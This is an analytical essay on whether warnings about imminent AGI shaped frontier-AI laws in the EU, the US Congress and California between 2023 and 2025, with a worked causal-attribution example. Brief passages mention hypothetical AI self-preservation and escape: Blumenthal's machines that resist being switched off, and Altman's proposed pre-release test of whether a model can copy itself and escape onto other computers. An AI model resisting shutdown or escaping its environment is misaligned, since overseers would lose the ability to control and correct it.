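# Whether imminent-AGI arguments changed legislative outcomes on frontier AI, 2023 to 2025

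## What counts as an argument changing a law

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Between 2023 and 2025, some scientists, company heads and campaigners told lawmakers that AGI, or AI able to cause a catastrophe, was only a few years away and that laws had to be passed before it arrived. Legislators in the European Union, the US Congress, California and New York were then considering rules for frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Some of those rules became law, some were much weakened during the legislative process, a governor vetoed one bill, and Congress passed no law on frontier models.

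A law passed after warnings about imminent AGI may not have been passed because of them. The same lawmakers were also hearing about child safety, states' rights, jobs, competition with China and the cost to industry, often from the same witnesses on the same afternoon.

### What people mean by AGI

Definitions of AGI differ. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines it as AI that matches the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. The paper scores systems on ten equally weighted cognitive abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. The paper deliberately leaves out economic value, so a system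 could score 100% and still not meet OpenAI's definition.

Others doubt that the comparison with people makes sense. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects several standard definitions, arguing that human cognition is not general either. The dispute is old. By 2023, Morris and colleagues had already reviewed nine definitions and case studies, according to the summary of their work in *Defining AI Agents* (2026). OpenAI's emphasis has also shifted. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 are less about a future AGI and more about the present.

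The ambiguity of "AGI" is a practical problem for lawmaking. A senator who hears "AGI in five years" may picture mass unemployment, a machine as intelligent as a university graduate, or something from a film, and these would require different laws.

### Four arguments that run together

All four of the arguments that matter came up at one hearing of a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee, on 25 July 2023.

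The imminent-AGI argument is that machines that can do most of what people do with their minds may be here within five years, so the legislature has to act now. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal whose research underlies much of modern AI, came closest to making this argument. He told senators that human-level intelligence could arrive "within a few years or decades", and he called the short end of that range, "say five years", really worrisome (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*).

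Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued mainly from near-term capability. An example of such an argument is that within three years a chatbot could talk an amateur through making a dangerous virus, so companies must test for that before release. This could be true without AGI. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) described a six-month study with biosecurity experts, which found that AI systems at the time could supply some of the hard steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that systems would supply the rest within two to three years. He treated loss of control over autonomous AI as a separate, long-term risk. He gave no date for it, said it was hard to approach from a policy perspective, and advised the senators to address it indirectly, through the nearer risks.

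His testimony also covered the pace of AI progress. By his estimates, the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, those rates come to roughly six- to twentyfold a year, and he concluded that Congress should write policy for the technology of two or three years ahead. The general pace argument is that AI changes too fast for anyone to know what it will do in two years, so the law must leave room to change with it. This argument does not include a date for AGI, and both supporters and opponents of a bill can use it. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave it as a reason for refusing to sign SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Gavin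 Newsom, the state's governor, objected that any workable framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself".

The present-harm argument rests on damage people can already see. Someone making it might say that pupils are sharing faked nude pictures of their classmates, so the law should apply to whoever makes the tool. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, was close to this position when he listed his priorities as "workers, kids, consumers, and national security".

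In practice, speakers mix them. In a single opening statement, Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, discussed machines that resist being switched off, biological dangers two years away, the speed of chips, and lost jobs. Reporters also mixed them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) reported that Amodei warned AI was much closer than anticipated to overtaking human intelligence, a claim that does not appear in his written testimony.

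Keeping the four apart matters because a legislator can think AGI is nonsense and still vote to make companies test whether their models could help someone build bioweapons. Her vote for a frontier bill would then not be evidence that the imminent-AGI argument worked. The same goes for supporters outside the legislature. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) quotes a warning Anthropic gave during the fight over SB 1047 that serious misuse could be "perhaps as little as 1-3 years" away. That warning is urgent, but its timeline is for misuse rather than for AGI.

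### Where an argument can act

An argument can affect whether a bill exists, what its text says, who joins the coalition for or against it, how members vote, and whether an executive signs. (The EU has no single executive with a veto. Its Parliament and its Council, where the member governments sit, must both agree.)

The effect on whether a bill exists may be the largest, but it is the hardest to see because there is no record of bills that were never written. *Gerrymandering Roll-Calls in Congress, 1879-2000* opens with a line from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider: "The definition of alternatives is the supreme instrument of power." Effects on the text are easier to trace because readers can compare successive drafts. A compute threshold, the number of training calculations above which a law's duties apply to a model, suggests that the drafters were thinking about the power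 of future models, while a list of banned deepfake uses suggests that they were not.

An argument can drive members out of a coalition as well as bring them in. Talk of AGI might attract worried scientists but put off start-up founders who find it absurd. In Kohler and Klaus's summary, opponents of SB 1047 said the bill rested on alarmist fantasies.

Floor votes are often poor evidence of whether an argument changed a law. CalMatters (2024), a nonprofit newsroom in Sacramento, reviewed more than a million votes by California legislators since 2017 and found that Democrats, who control both houses, voted "no" less than 1% of the time. Members who dislike a bill tend to skip the vote, which counts the same as a "no". LAist found the same pattern in a later year, when the average Democrat voted "no" fewer than nine times in about 2,200 opportunities and missed close to 100 votes.

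Of the 2,403 California bills that died in one recent two-year session, only 25 failed because a majority voted "no", the Santa Barbara Independent reported. Most of the others were stopped by procedural tactics that left little record of who was responsible. A December count by CalMatters (2024) found 364 bills that their own authors had withdrawn. Newsom vetoed 189 of the 2,252 bills that legislators sent him, more than seven times the 25 they had voted down.

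### The pivotal actor

The pivotal actor is the lawmaker or executive whose change of mind would have changed the outcome. The idea comes from the study of Congress. Krehbiel argues in *Pivotal Politics* that the vote that counts is usually the one that lets supporters end a filibuster (in the US Senate, 60 of 100) or override a president's veto (two-thirds of each chamber), rather than the one that gives a bill its bare majority. Nyhan (2010) identifies the two legislators who cast these votes by ranking all legislators from most liberal to most conservative and counting along the ranking.

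In this model, an argument may decide the outcome by converting one pivotal member, even though converting thirty members at the wrong end of the row would change nothing. Placing members in a single ideological row is a weakness of the model for AI. Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, had written an AI bill together by the summer of 2023, so the pivotal senator on AI need not be an ideological moderate. The model also largely leaves out committee chairs and party leaders, who can keep a bill from reaching the floor.

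### Four tests

The easiest check is whether a person's position changed after they heard the argument. A legislator who backed regulation before anyone mentioned AGI to her did not do so because of AGI. A change that came after the argument is less conclusive, because an amendment, a poll or a call from a donor in the same month could also explain it.

One test is whether the pivotal actor gave the argument as a reason. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is unusually easy to judge this way, because he was clearly pivotal and explained his reasons in a letter. He objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. He agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but the letter does not mention AGI.

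One should probably not make much of that. In *Explaining Explanations*, Grose, Malhotra and Van Houweling (2015) sent each of the 100 US senators two letters about immigration reform, one for and one against, after a vote that had in effect killed the bill. The senators were as open about their votes with constituents who disagreed with them as with those who agreed, but they changed their explanations. A senator who had voted for reform would tell a constituent who opposed it about the extra money for border security that she also supported. In a second experiment, members of the public read such letters. The tailored ones won more support than a plain account of the vote, and many readers came away with the wrong idea of the senator's position.

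A lawmaker's stated reason is evidence of what he thought his audience would accept, and it may differ from his real reason. Someone frightened by the AGI warnings might keep quiet for fear of sounding like a crank, and someone indifferent to them might repeat them to please a donor or a scientist. Statements deserve more weight when they are private, come before the vote, or hurt the speaker's interests.

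The main question is whether the outcome would have been the same without the argument, and nobody can observe the answer. This test can also give the wrong result when more than one cause would have been enough. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2018) give the example of two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she had not thrown. By the simple test, Suzy's throw did not cause the breakage, which is plainly wrong. The same problem arises with a bill that industry lobbying and objections to state regulation would each have defeated on their own.

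Chockler and Halpern's "Responsibility and Blame" defines a factor's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(N+1), where N is the number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor. In an election won 6–5, every winning vote is already decisive, so each scores 1. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each vote scores 1/6.

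One test is whether a similar bill without the argument fared differently. Newsom wrote that in the 30 days before his veto of SB 1047 he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI. Those bills also differed from SB 1047 in what they required and of whom, so their signing is only weak evidence that arguments about present harm fare better than arguments about catastrophe. Well-matched pairs are rare. The closest is SB 1047 and SB 53, the narrower California bill that Newsom signed a year later, but the two bills differed in the duties they imposed as well as in the arguments made for them.

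### A worked example

In a hypothetical chamber of 80 seats, a bill needs 41 votes to pass. A frontier-AI bill gets 49 ayes and 14 noes, and 17 members do not vote. Afterwards, twelve of the 49 tell reporters that they voted for it because of the prospect of AGI within five years.

Six of the twelve had already voted for the bill in committee, before any witness mentioned AGI, so the argument moved at most six votes. Without those six, the bill would still have passed, with 43 ayes instead of 49. If the argument had moved all twelve, the bill would have had 37 ayes without it and failed. Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, each aye scores 1/9, because eight other members would have to defect before it became decisive. The argument, counted as one cause that moved six members, scores 1/4, because after three other defections, losing those six as well would have left the bill with 40 ayes,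 one short of the 41 it needed.

The bill passed with eight votes to spare, but a month earlier the sponsor had only 38 votes, including those of the six converts. She then cut a clause that made developers liable for damage, a trade group dropped its opposition, and eleven members switched together to supporting the bill. Without the cut, the bill would have failed by three votes. The close fight was therefore over the liability clause, and it was settled before the roll call.

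The sponsor may also have written the bill in the first place because a scientist had frightened her about AGI, in which case there would have been no bill to count without the argument.

If the governor vetoes the bill, an override takes two-thirds of the chamber, or 54 votes, and the sponsor has only 49. The governor is then pivotal, and the six converts and the eleven matter only if their support influenced his decision.

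### The fights, 2023 to 2025

The pivotal actor is easy to identify when a governor decided whether to sign or veto a bill, but doing so in other cases takes more judgement. Two terms need explaining. A moratorium on state AI laws is a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Chapter amendments are changes that a New York governor negotiates as a condition of signing a bill, and that the legislature later enacts in a separate bill.

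| Fight | Date | Body | Outcome | Pivotal actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose AI models | Political deal December 2023; in force August 2024 | European Parliament and Council | Passed, with the strictest duties only for models with "systemic risk" | France, Germany and Italy, which with one more government could have blocked the Act in the Council |
| Federal frontier-AI bills | 2023–2025 | US Congress | None became law | Party leaders and committee chairs who decide what reaches the floor |
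| SB 1047 | August–September 2024 | California | Legislature passed it; governor vetoed it | Governor Gavin Newsom |
| Moratorium on state AI laws | May–July 2025; second attempt late 2025 | US Congress | Senate struck it out 99–1 in July; the second attempt also failed in Congress | Republican senators unwilling to override their states |
| SB 53 | September 2025 | California | Legislature passed it; governor signed it | Governor Gavin Newsom |
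| RAISE Act | June–December 2025 | New York | Legislature passed it; governor signed it subject to chapter amendments | Governor Kathy Hochul |

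## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, 2023 to 2025

The European Union was the first of the four jurisdictions to pass binding rules for the most capable AI models. The rules are one chapter of the AI Act, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in April 2021. Most of the Act deals with other things, such as police use of facial recognition and software that screens job applicants. Under EU procedure, the Parliament and the Council each settle a position on a proposal, then negotiate a common text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. The chapter on models was added late in this process and nearly prevented the rest of the Act from passing.

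### A law about uses

The 2021 proposal sorted AI by its use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring, and class others as high-risk, including hiring, exam marking and border control. Companies supplying high-risk systems would have to assess the risks, keep logs and make sure a person could step in. Few or no rules would apply to most other AI.

A large language model has no single intended use, so it did not clearly fit the proposal. If a small firm in Lyon built a tool for ranking job applicants on top of a Californian company's model, the firm would have to meet all the high-risk duties and the Californian company would have none. Those duties included giving an account of the data behind the tool, which only the Californian company could do.

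The Council, which represents national governments, added provisions on general-purpose AI to its draft of the AI Act during 2022, when France and then the Czech Republic held its presidency. The position it settled on 6 December 2022 would have extended some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, and left the details to the Commission. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, when officials had already been negotiating the wording for months, so neither ChatGPT nor any warning from 2023 can explain why the Act covers general-purpose AI at all.

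ChatGPT does help explain what Parliament did next. In May 2023 its two lead committees adopted a draft position by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act*, described tailor-made rules for "foundation models like GPT". Developers train a foundation model on broad data, and others can adapt it to many tasks (the final Act uses "general-purpose AI model" instead). Parliament wanted the developer of every foundation model, large or small, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and to give firms building on the model the information they needed. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. The full Parliament approved its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions,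 according to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

### The warnings of 2023

Two public warnings appeared between ChatGPT's release and the June vote. The first, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of powerful technologies. Its signatories, who eventually numbered more than 31,000, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not. They questioned whether people should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and in the same paragraph they worried about propaganda and lost jobs. They gave no date for AGI, although a demand for an immediate halt makes little sense unless the danger is close.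 They also wanted new regulators, outside audits, liability for harm, and official tracking of highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power.

Twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) who were working on the Act replied to the pause letter in April with a public letter. They came from five political groups, from the Greens to the conservative ECR, and included both of Parliament's lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache. They wrote that "the recent advent of and widespread public access to powerful AI" and a year of rapid improvement had made them reconsider their work. The Act covered specific high-risk uses, and they now believed it also needed rules for general-purpose systems. They shared some of the pause letter's concerns and accepted what they took to be its core message, that powerful AI needed serious political attention, but disagreed with "some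 of its more alarmist statements". They promised rules for foundation models within the Act and asked von der Leyen and President Biden to call a world summit. They did not endorse a pause or mention AGI.

This is a pace argument. The members' letter is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT influenced them, since they listed public access to AI first among their reasons and had no obvious motive to exaggerate it. It is harder to tell from their letter whether the pause letter also influenced them, because politicians who privately found the talk of replacement by machines persuasive might still have called it alarmist in public. At the least, the pause letter gave them an occasion to announce model rules while the world's press was watching, which may have made the rules harder to drop later.

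The other warning, released on 30 May 2023, is a single sentence that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories. Parliament's committees had adopted their foundation-model rules nearly three weeks earlier, so the statement could have affected only the June plenary vote, which was not close.

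In her State of the Union speech on 13 September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen (2023), read the sentence out in full to the Parliament. She added that AI was "moving faster than even its developers anticipated" and that the window for guiding it was narrowing, but she asked for no new duty on the most powerful models. She urged Parliament and the Council to adopt the AI Act soon and proposed an international panel of scientists on AI, modelled on the one for climate change. In the same speech, she announced that Europe would open its public supercomputers to AI start-ups for training models. She also asked Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, to write a report on European competitiveness, which would later matter to the Act.

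### The autumn deadlock

Spain held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023 and so negotiated for the EU governments. Before the trilogue of 24 October, it circulated a plan with three tiers. Some transparency duties would apply to all foundation models. More duties would apply to "very capable" models, identified by the computing power used to train them. A separate tier would cover general-purpose systems with very large numbers of business or retail users.

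Lawyers at Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that a deal along these lines seemed within reach after the October meeting. Parliament had dropped its demand that every foundation model follow the same rules, and the stricter duties would fall mainly on leading companies, most of them not European. Spain followed with a draft on 5 November. Two days later it proposed that the Commission alone should investigate and enforce some of the duties on foundation models, with access to the models. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reports that, for "high-impact" models, the Commission would also have to use adversarial evaluations, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

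Several kinds of organisation wanted a tier for the largest models. RCG, a group that studies global catastrophic risks, asked for a category of "frontier models", defined at first by compute thresholds and subject to especially strict rules, with no exemption for open-source releases. It also argued that tiers would ease concerns about how burdensome the obligations would be. Supporters of the Spanish plan also included anti-monopoly campaigners. The Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* records a joint letter about developers' accountability, which one could sign without any view on when AGI would come.

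Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, objected on the day of the October trilogue in a joint statement with an industry association and two smaller firms. The statement, the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), accepts tiers in principle but rejects using computing power to define them. The companies argued that the amount of computation used in training has no bearing on a model's risk, that any fixed threshold would soon be out of date, and that developers could easily get round it. They also feared the cost of compliance.

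The companies proposed instead to divide models by openness. A developer that published its model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would only have to provide documentation, test the model internally and cooperate with the authorities. Closed models of any size would face outside testing before release and independent audits afterwards. This would have put the heavier duties on companies such as OpenAI and let a European firm avoid them by publishing. The companies listed systemic risks among the things closed developers should have to assess, so they were not denying that models could pose such risks.

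The talks broke down on 10 November. France and Germany told the other negotiators that they wanted the approach to foundation models withdrawn, and Parliament's team ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told the IAPP that when he left the room he would have put the Act's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%". A few days later his estimate was back up to even odds.

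Italy joined France and Germany in a short position paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). The three governments argued that the Act regulates the application of AI rather than the technology, because "the inherent risks lie in the application". They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and rejected a two-tier system outright. They wanted what they called mandatory self-regulation instead, through a code of conduct. Each developer would have to publish a model card describing the model's size, intended use, limits, known biases and security tests. A governance body could help write the guidelines and check the cards. Developers would face no sanctions at first. If they repeatedly broke the code during an observation period and failed to correct the breaches, the EU could introduce penalties after a study of their likely effects.

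One reason the three governments gave was that they wanted "European players" to emerge in a global race for AI. US legislators would later voice the same worry about competition with China. The governments' paper does not mention the warnings about extinction.

The players they had in mind were most plausibly Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, pointed out that Mistral's lobbying was handled by its co-founder Cédric O, who was France's digital minister until 2022 and was close to President Macron. Germany's government enthusiastically supported Aleph Alpha, which SAP and Bosch had funded. By the start of December, researchers at Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre that studies foundation models, were also describing Mistral as a loud critic of the Act's compliance burden.

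Some campaigners blamed the American companies instead. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* attributes the reversal to visits by the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, and reports that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. That figure is weak evidence here, because it measures access to the Commission, which was proposing a two-tier compromise at the time. The resistance came from the French, German and Italian governments. The same group's account of Mistral fits the timing better, since the company opened a Brussels lobbying office that summer with O in charge of EU relations. Nobody has published a document showing that O changed Macron's mind, and Macron may have needed no persuading to protect a French company, but the motive was industrial in either case.

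Parliament would not accept the paper. Voss, a Christian Democrat who was not hostile to business, replied that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for other firms, all of which Parliament was already asking for. A technical meeting on 27 November made no progress, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The next day, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that dropping foundation models from the Act would make it "a historic failure".

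That quotation comes from Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), by the researcher Jascha Bareis. He argued that the three governments' plan would move the cost of compliance from a few large developers to thousands of small firms and public agencies that build on their models, and that a hidden bias or security flaw in one model would spread to all of them. This was one of the sharper arguments for strict rules that autumn, but Bareis dismissed talk of an AI revolution and accused technology companies of using an "alarmist and messianic narrative" to pressure regulators.

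### The December deal

The last trilogue of the year began on 6 December 2023. Time was short because Parliament faced elections the following June, and a new Parliament and Commission might have started over. Pride was also a factor. Benifei had told the IAPP in November that the EU wanted to put its "chip on the table" after an American executive order, a British summit on AI safety and a G7 code of conduct.

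Negotiators had reached provisional terms for general-purpose AI models by early morning on 7 December. The IAPP, citing a document seen by Reuters, reported that the Commission would keep a list of models posing a "systemic risk" and that developers of general-purpose AI would have to publish detailed summaries of their training content. The talks then stalled over police use of AI, and negotiators announced a full agreement late on 8 December.

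The final Act places duties on the developers of nearly all general-purpose AI models. They must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model openly under a free licence are exempt from the documentation duties but not the copyright ones. Developers of models with systemic risk, whether open or closed, must also conduct adversarial and other tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering.

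The Act presumes that a model belongs in the stricter group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations). A common rule of thumb estimates this total as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. By this estimate, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twelfth of the threshold, while one with 500 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25, just over it. Outside estimates at the time put GPT-4 above the threshold and the published European models below it. California's SB 1047 later used a threshold ten times as high.

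Aleph Alpha's objection to compute is partly right. If algorithms double in efficiency every year, as Amodei estimated for the US Senate, then three years later a developer could match the ability of a model trained with 10^25 operations using an eighth of the computation, and stay under the limit. A large training run also shows only that a model is probably capable, and is little evidence of what its users will do with it. The Act addresses this by only presuming that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk. The developer may argue that it doesn't, and the Commission may change the threshold or designate a smaller model on other grounds. One of those grounds is having at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, which looks like a remnant of Spain's tier for widely used systems.

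Ministers from the three governments gave no verifiable explanation for giving way, but comparing their paper with the Act suggests that they may have accepted tiers in binding law, which they had opposed, in return for concessions. The Act lets developers show compliance by following a code of practice, a role the paper had wanted for codes of conduct. It also delays fines on model developers until a year after the duties begin, which resembles the paper's proposed period without sanctions. The heavier duties did not apply to the three countries' own companies, at least at first.

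France, Germany and Italy could have insisted on more. The Council approves a law of this kind if at least 55% of the governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, vote for it. The three countries have close to half of that population, but a blocking minority needs four governments. They did not look for a fourth, and all the governments approved the Act.

Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to its press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Act would still have passed if 238 of the members in favour had voted against it. Quoted in the release, Benifei credits the Act with protecting workers and fighting discrimination, and Tudorache predicts that AI will force a rethinking of education, labour markets and warfare. Neither mentions AGI there. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024.

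### Which text came from which argument

The copyright duties are the easiest to trace. Europe's creative industries wanted to know what developers had trained their models on, and Meyer identified this as the main reason they took the opposite side from the rest of European industry. Musicians and publishers would have wanted such a duty even if AI had stopped improving in 2022. Parliament's June text included a version of it.

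The duty to inform downstream firms had even wider support. Parliament wanted it, the model cards proposed by the three governments would have provided some of the same information, and the European AI Forum had asked closed developers to share documentation with the companies that build on their models. The duty would therefore almost certainly have survived without the warnings. The exemption for open models and the role of codes owe more to industrial policy, for the reasons given above.

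The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its front, list the risks the drafters had in mind for the systemic-risk tier. Some, such as disinformation and discrimination, are familiar from older debates. Others are dangers that AI scientists had been describing: help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves or train other models, and loss of human control because a model is not aligned with human intentions. This second group would probably not be in the recitals if nobody had warned legislators about future capability. The drafters gave no date for any of these risks, and the term "artificial general intelligence" does not appear in the Act.

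The duties come from more than one source. "Systemic risk" was already a term in the Digital Services Act of 2022, which makes the largest online platforms assess the harm they may do to society. EU lawyers could have applied that scheme to AI without being influenced by arguments about superintelligence, and Spain's user-based tier suggests that they had it in mind. Parliament's June text also contained a duty to reduce risks, which covered all foundation models, and the December deal limited it to a few.

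A high compute threshold, which limited the strict rules to the very largest models, therefore suited two groups. People worried about dangerous capabilities wanted strict rules for the most powerful systems, while people worried about the effect on Mistral and Aleph Alpha wanted any strict rules to fall on other companies. If either group had been absent, the cut-off might have ended up in much the same place, which is the difficulty Chockler and Halpern illustrate with the two children and the bottle.

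The EU would most likely have regulated general-purpose models without the warnings of 2023, mainly through documentation and copyright rules. The warnings probably added some of the upper tier's content, especially on weapons and loss of control, but most of that rests on arguments about near-term capabilities. The claim that AGI would arrive within a few years cannot be shown to have changed a vote, and the pivotal governments acted on a different concern.

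### The code of practice and the calls for delay

The duties on new models began on 2 August 2025. The Act states them in a few lines, so the code of practice explaining how developers could meet them was important. Independent experts appointed by the Commission's new AI Office drafted the code over about a year, with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while a much longer chapter on safety and security is only for developers of systemic-risk models.

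Bengio, who had told the US Senate that human-level AI might be five years away, chaired one of the groups that wrote the safety chapter. Under the chapter, developers commit to assessing four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must say in advance what level of risk they will accept and what they will do as a model approaches it. A scientist who took imminent AGI seriously thus directly influenced the wording of official rules, because the Act already contained a systemic-risk tier for experts to fill in. The experts could not, however, add duties that the Act lacked.

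Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, which covers catastrophic risks, and declined the part about copyright.

A week before the code came out, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, complained of unclear and overlapping regulation and asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on both the high-risk rules and the model rules. The Commission refused within days, and the model rules took effect on time. The pressure then shifted to the high-risk rules, which were due a year later. In September 2025 Draghi, who had published a report on competitiveness the year before, proposed pausing those rules until their drawbacks were clearer.

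By May 2025, von der Leyen was making a stronger claim about AI than any in her 2023 speech. She told a conference on the EU budget that when governments negotiated the current budget, they expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, and that the Commission now expected it in 2026. She argued that the next seven-year budget had to be more flexible because nobody could plan that far ahead for a technology moving so fast, but she drew no conclusion about safety rules. In February, at an AI summit in Paris, she had announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment, including very large computing centres for training models.

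In November 2025 a group of scientists published an open letter asking her to retract the forecast. They objected that it had no scientific basis and repeated the marketing of companies that profit from such expectations. This objection would apply equally if she had used the forecast to argue for a moratorium, because it concerns the evidence.

This episode is better evidence of whether imminence arguments move legislators than the dispute over the date. The head of the Commission claimed that human-level AI would arrive within a year and used that claim to ask for faster spending. Six months later, her Commission proposed delaying part of the AI Act. A leader who believes that human-level AI is near may conclude that her continent must build it before others do. Advocates of restraint had often assumed that politicians who accepted short timelines would need little further persuasion to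 support restraint.

### The Omnibus and the powers of August 2026

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its main practical argument was that the technical standards companies needed to comply with the high-risk rules were not ready. Talks between Parliament and the Council ended without agreement in late April 2026 over issues unrelated to frontier models. According to heise online's *Blockade in Brussels*, the disputes were over exceptions for machinery, which manufacturers wanted as relief from double regulation, and a ban on apps that undress people in photographs, which legislators wanted in order to stop an abuse that was already happening.

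The two sides reached agreement later in the spring and summer. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date the changes took effect. Duties for high-risk AI that companies had expected in August 2026 now begin on 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as machines and medical devices, are delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

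It left the duties on general-purpose models in force. The rules for high-risk uses, the centre of the original 2021 proposal, do not yet apply, while the chapter that three governments tried to remove in 2023 already does. The survival of the model duties should not be credited to fear of AGI, since they had begun a year earlier, most of the biggest developers had signed the code, and few European manufacturers had anything to gain from suspending them.

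The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer, test a model itself or through outside experts, and order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

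## The US Congress, 2023 to 2025: hearings on AGI and no frontier law

When ChatGPT appeared, the EU already had a bill that legislators could amend, but Congress did not. Federal rules for frontier models needed a new bill, which would have to get through a committee and then win floor time in both chambers. No such rules got that far. Members heard about AGI by name from the people building it, and a few said the warnings had affected them.

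### Altman before the Senate, May 2023

On 16 May 2023 the Judiciary subcommittee that would later hear Amodei and Bengio questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, testified with him. Altman proposed a federal agency that would license models above some level of capability. Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, said she could not picture a licensing scheme for anything so vast. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), records Altman's reply that existing models did not need licences, but that the systems built as companies approached AGI should have them. He gave no date for AGI, saying "this may take a long time. I'm not sure." Marcus thought AGI was not close and guessed it was fifty years away. Altman came nearest to the imminent-AGI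 argument towards the end of the hearing, when he said that more capable systems were "maybe not super far" away.

Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, read out an old sentence in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman replied by talking about jobs. Marcus pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not said what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", without saying how.

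The senators mostly asked about other things. Amy Klobuchar worried about false polling-place information, Marsha Blackburn about songs in the style of Garth Brooks, and Jon Ossoff about children. Near the end, Josh Hawley listed the possible harms as lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinion, and damage to elections.

John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, was the only senator to make extinction the premise of a question. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and to name two or three rules they would write. Altman suggested the licensing agency, independent audits, and tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers.

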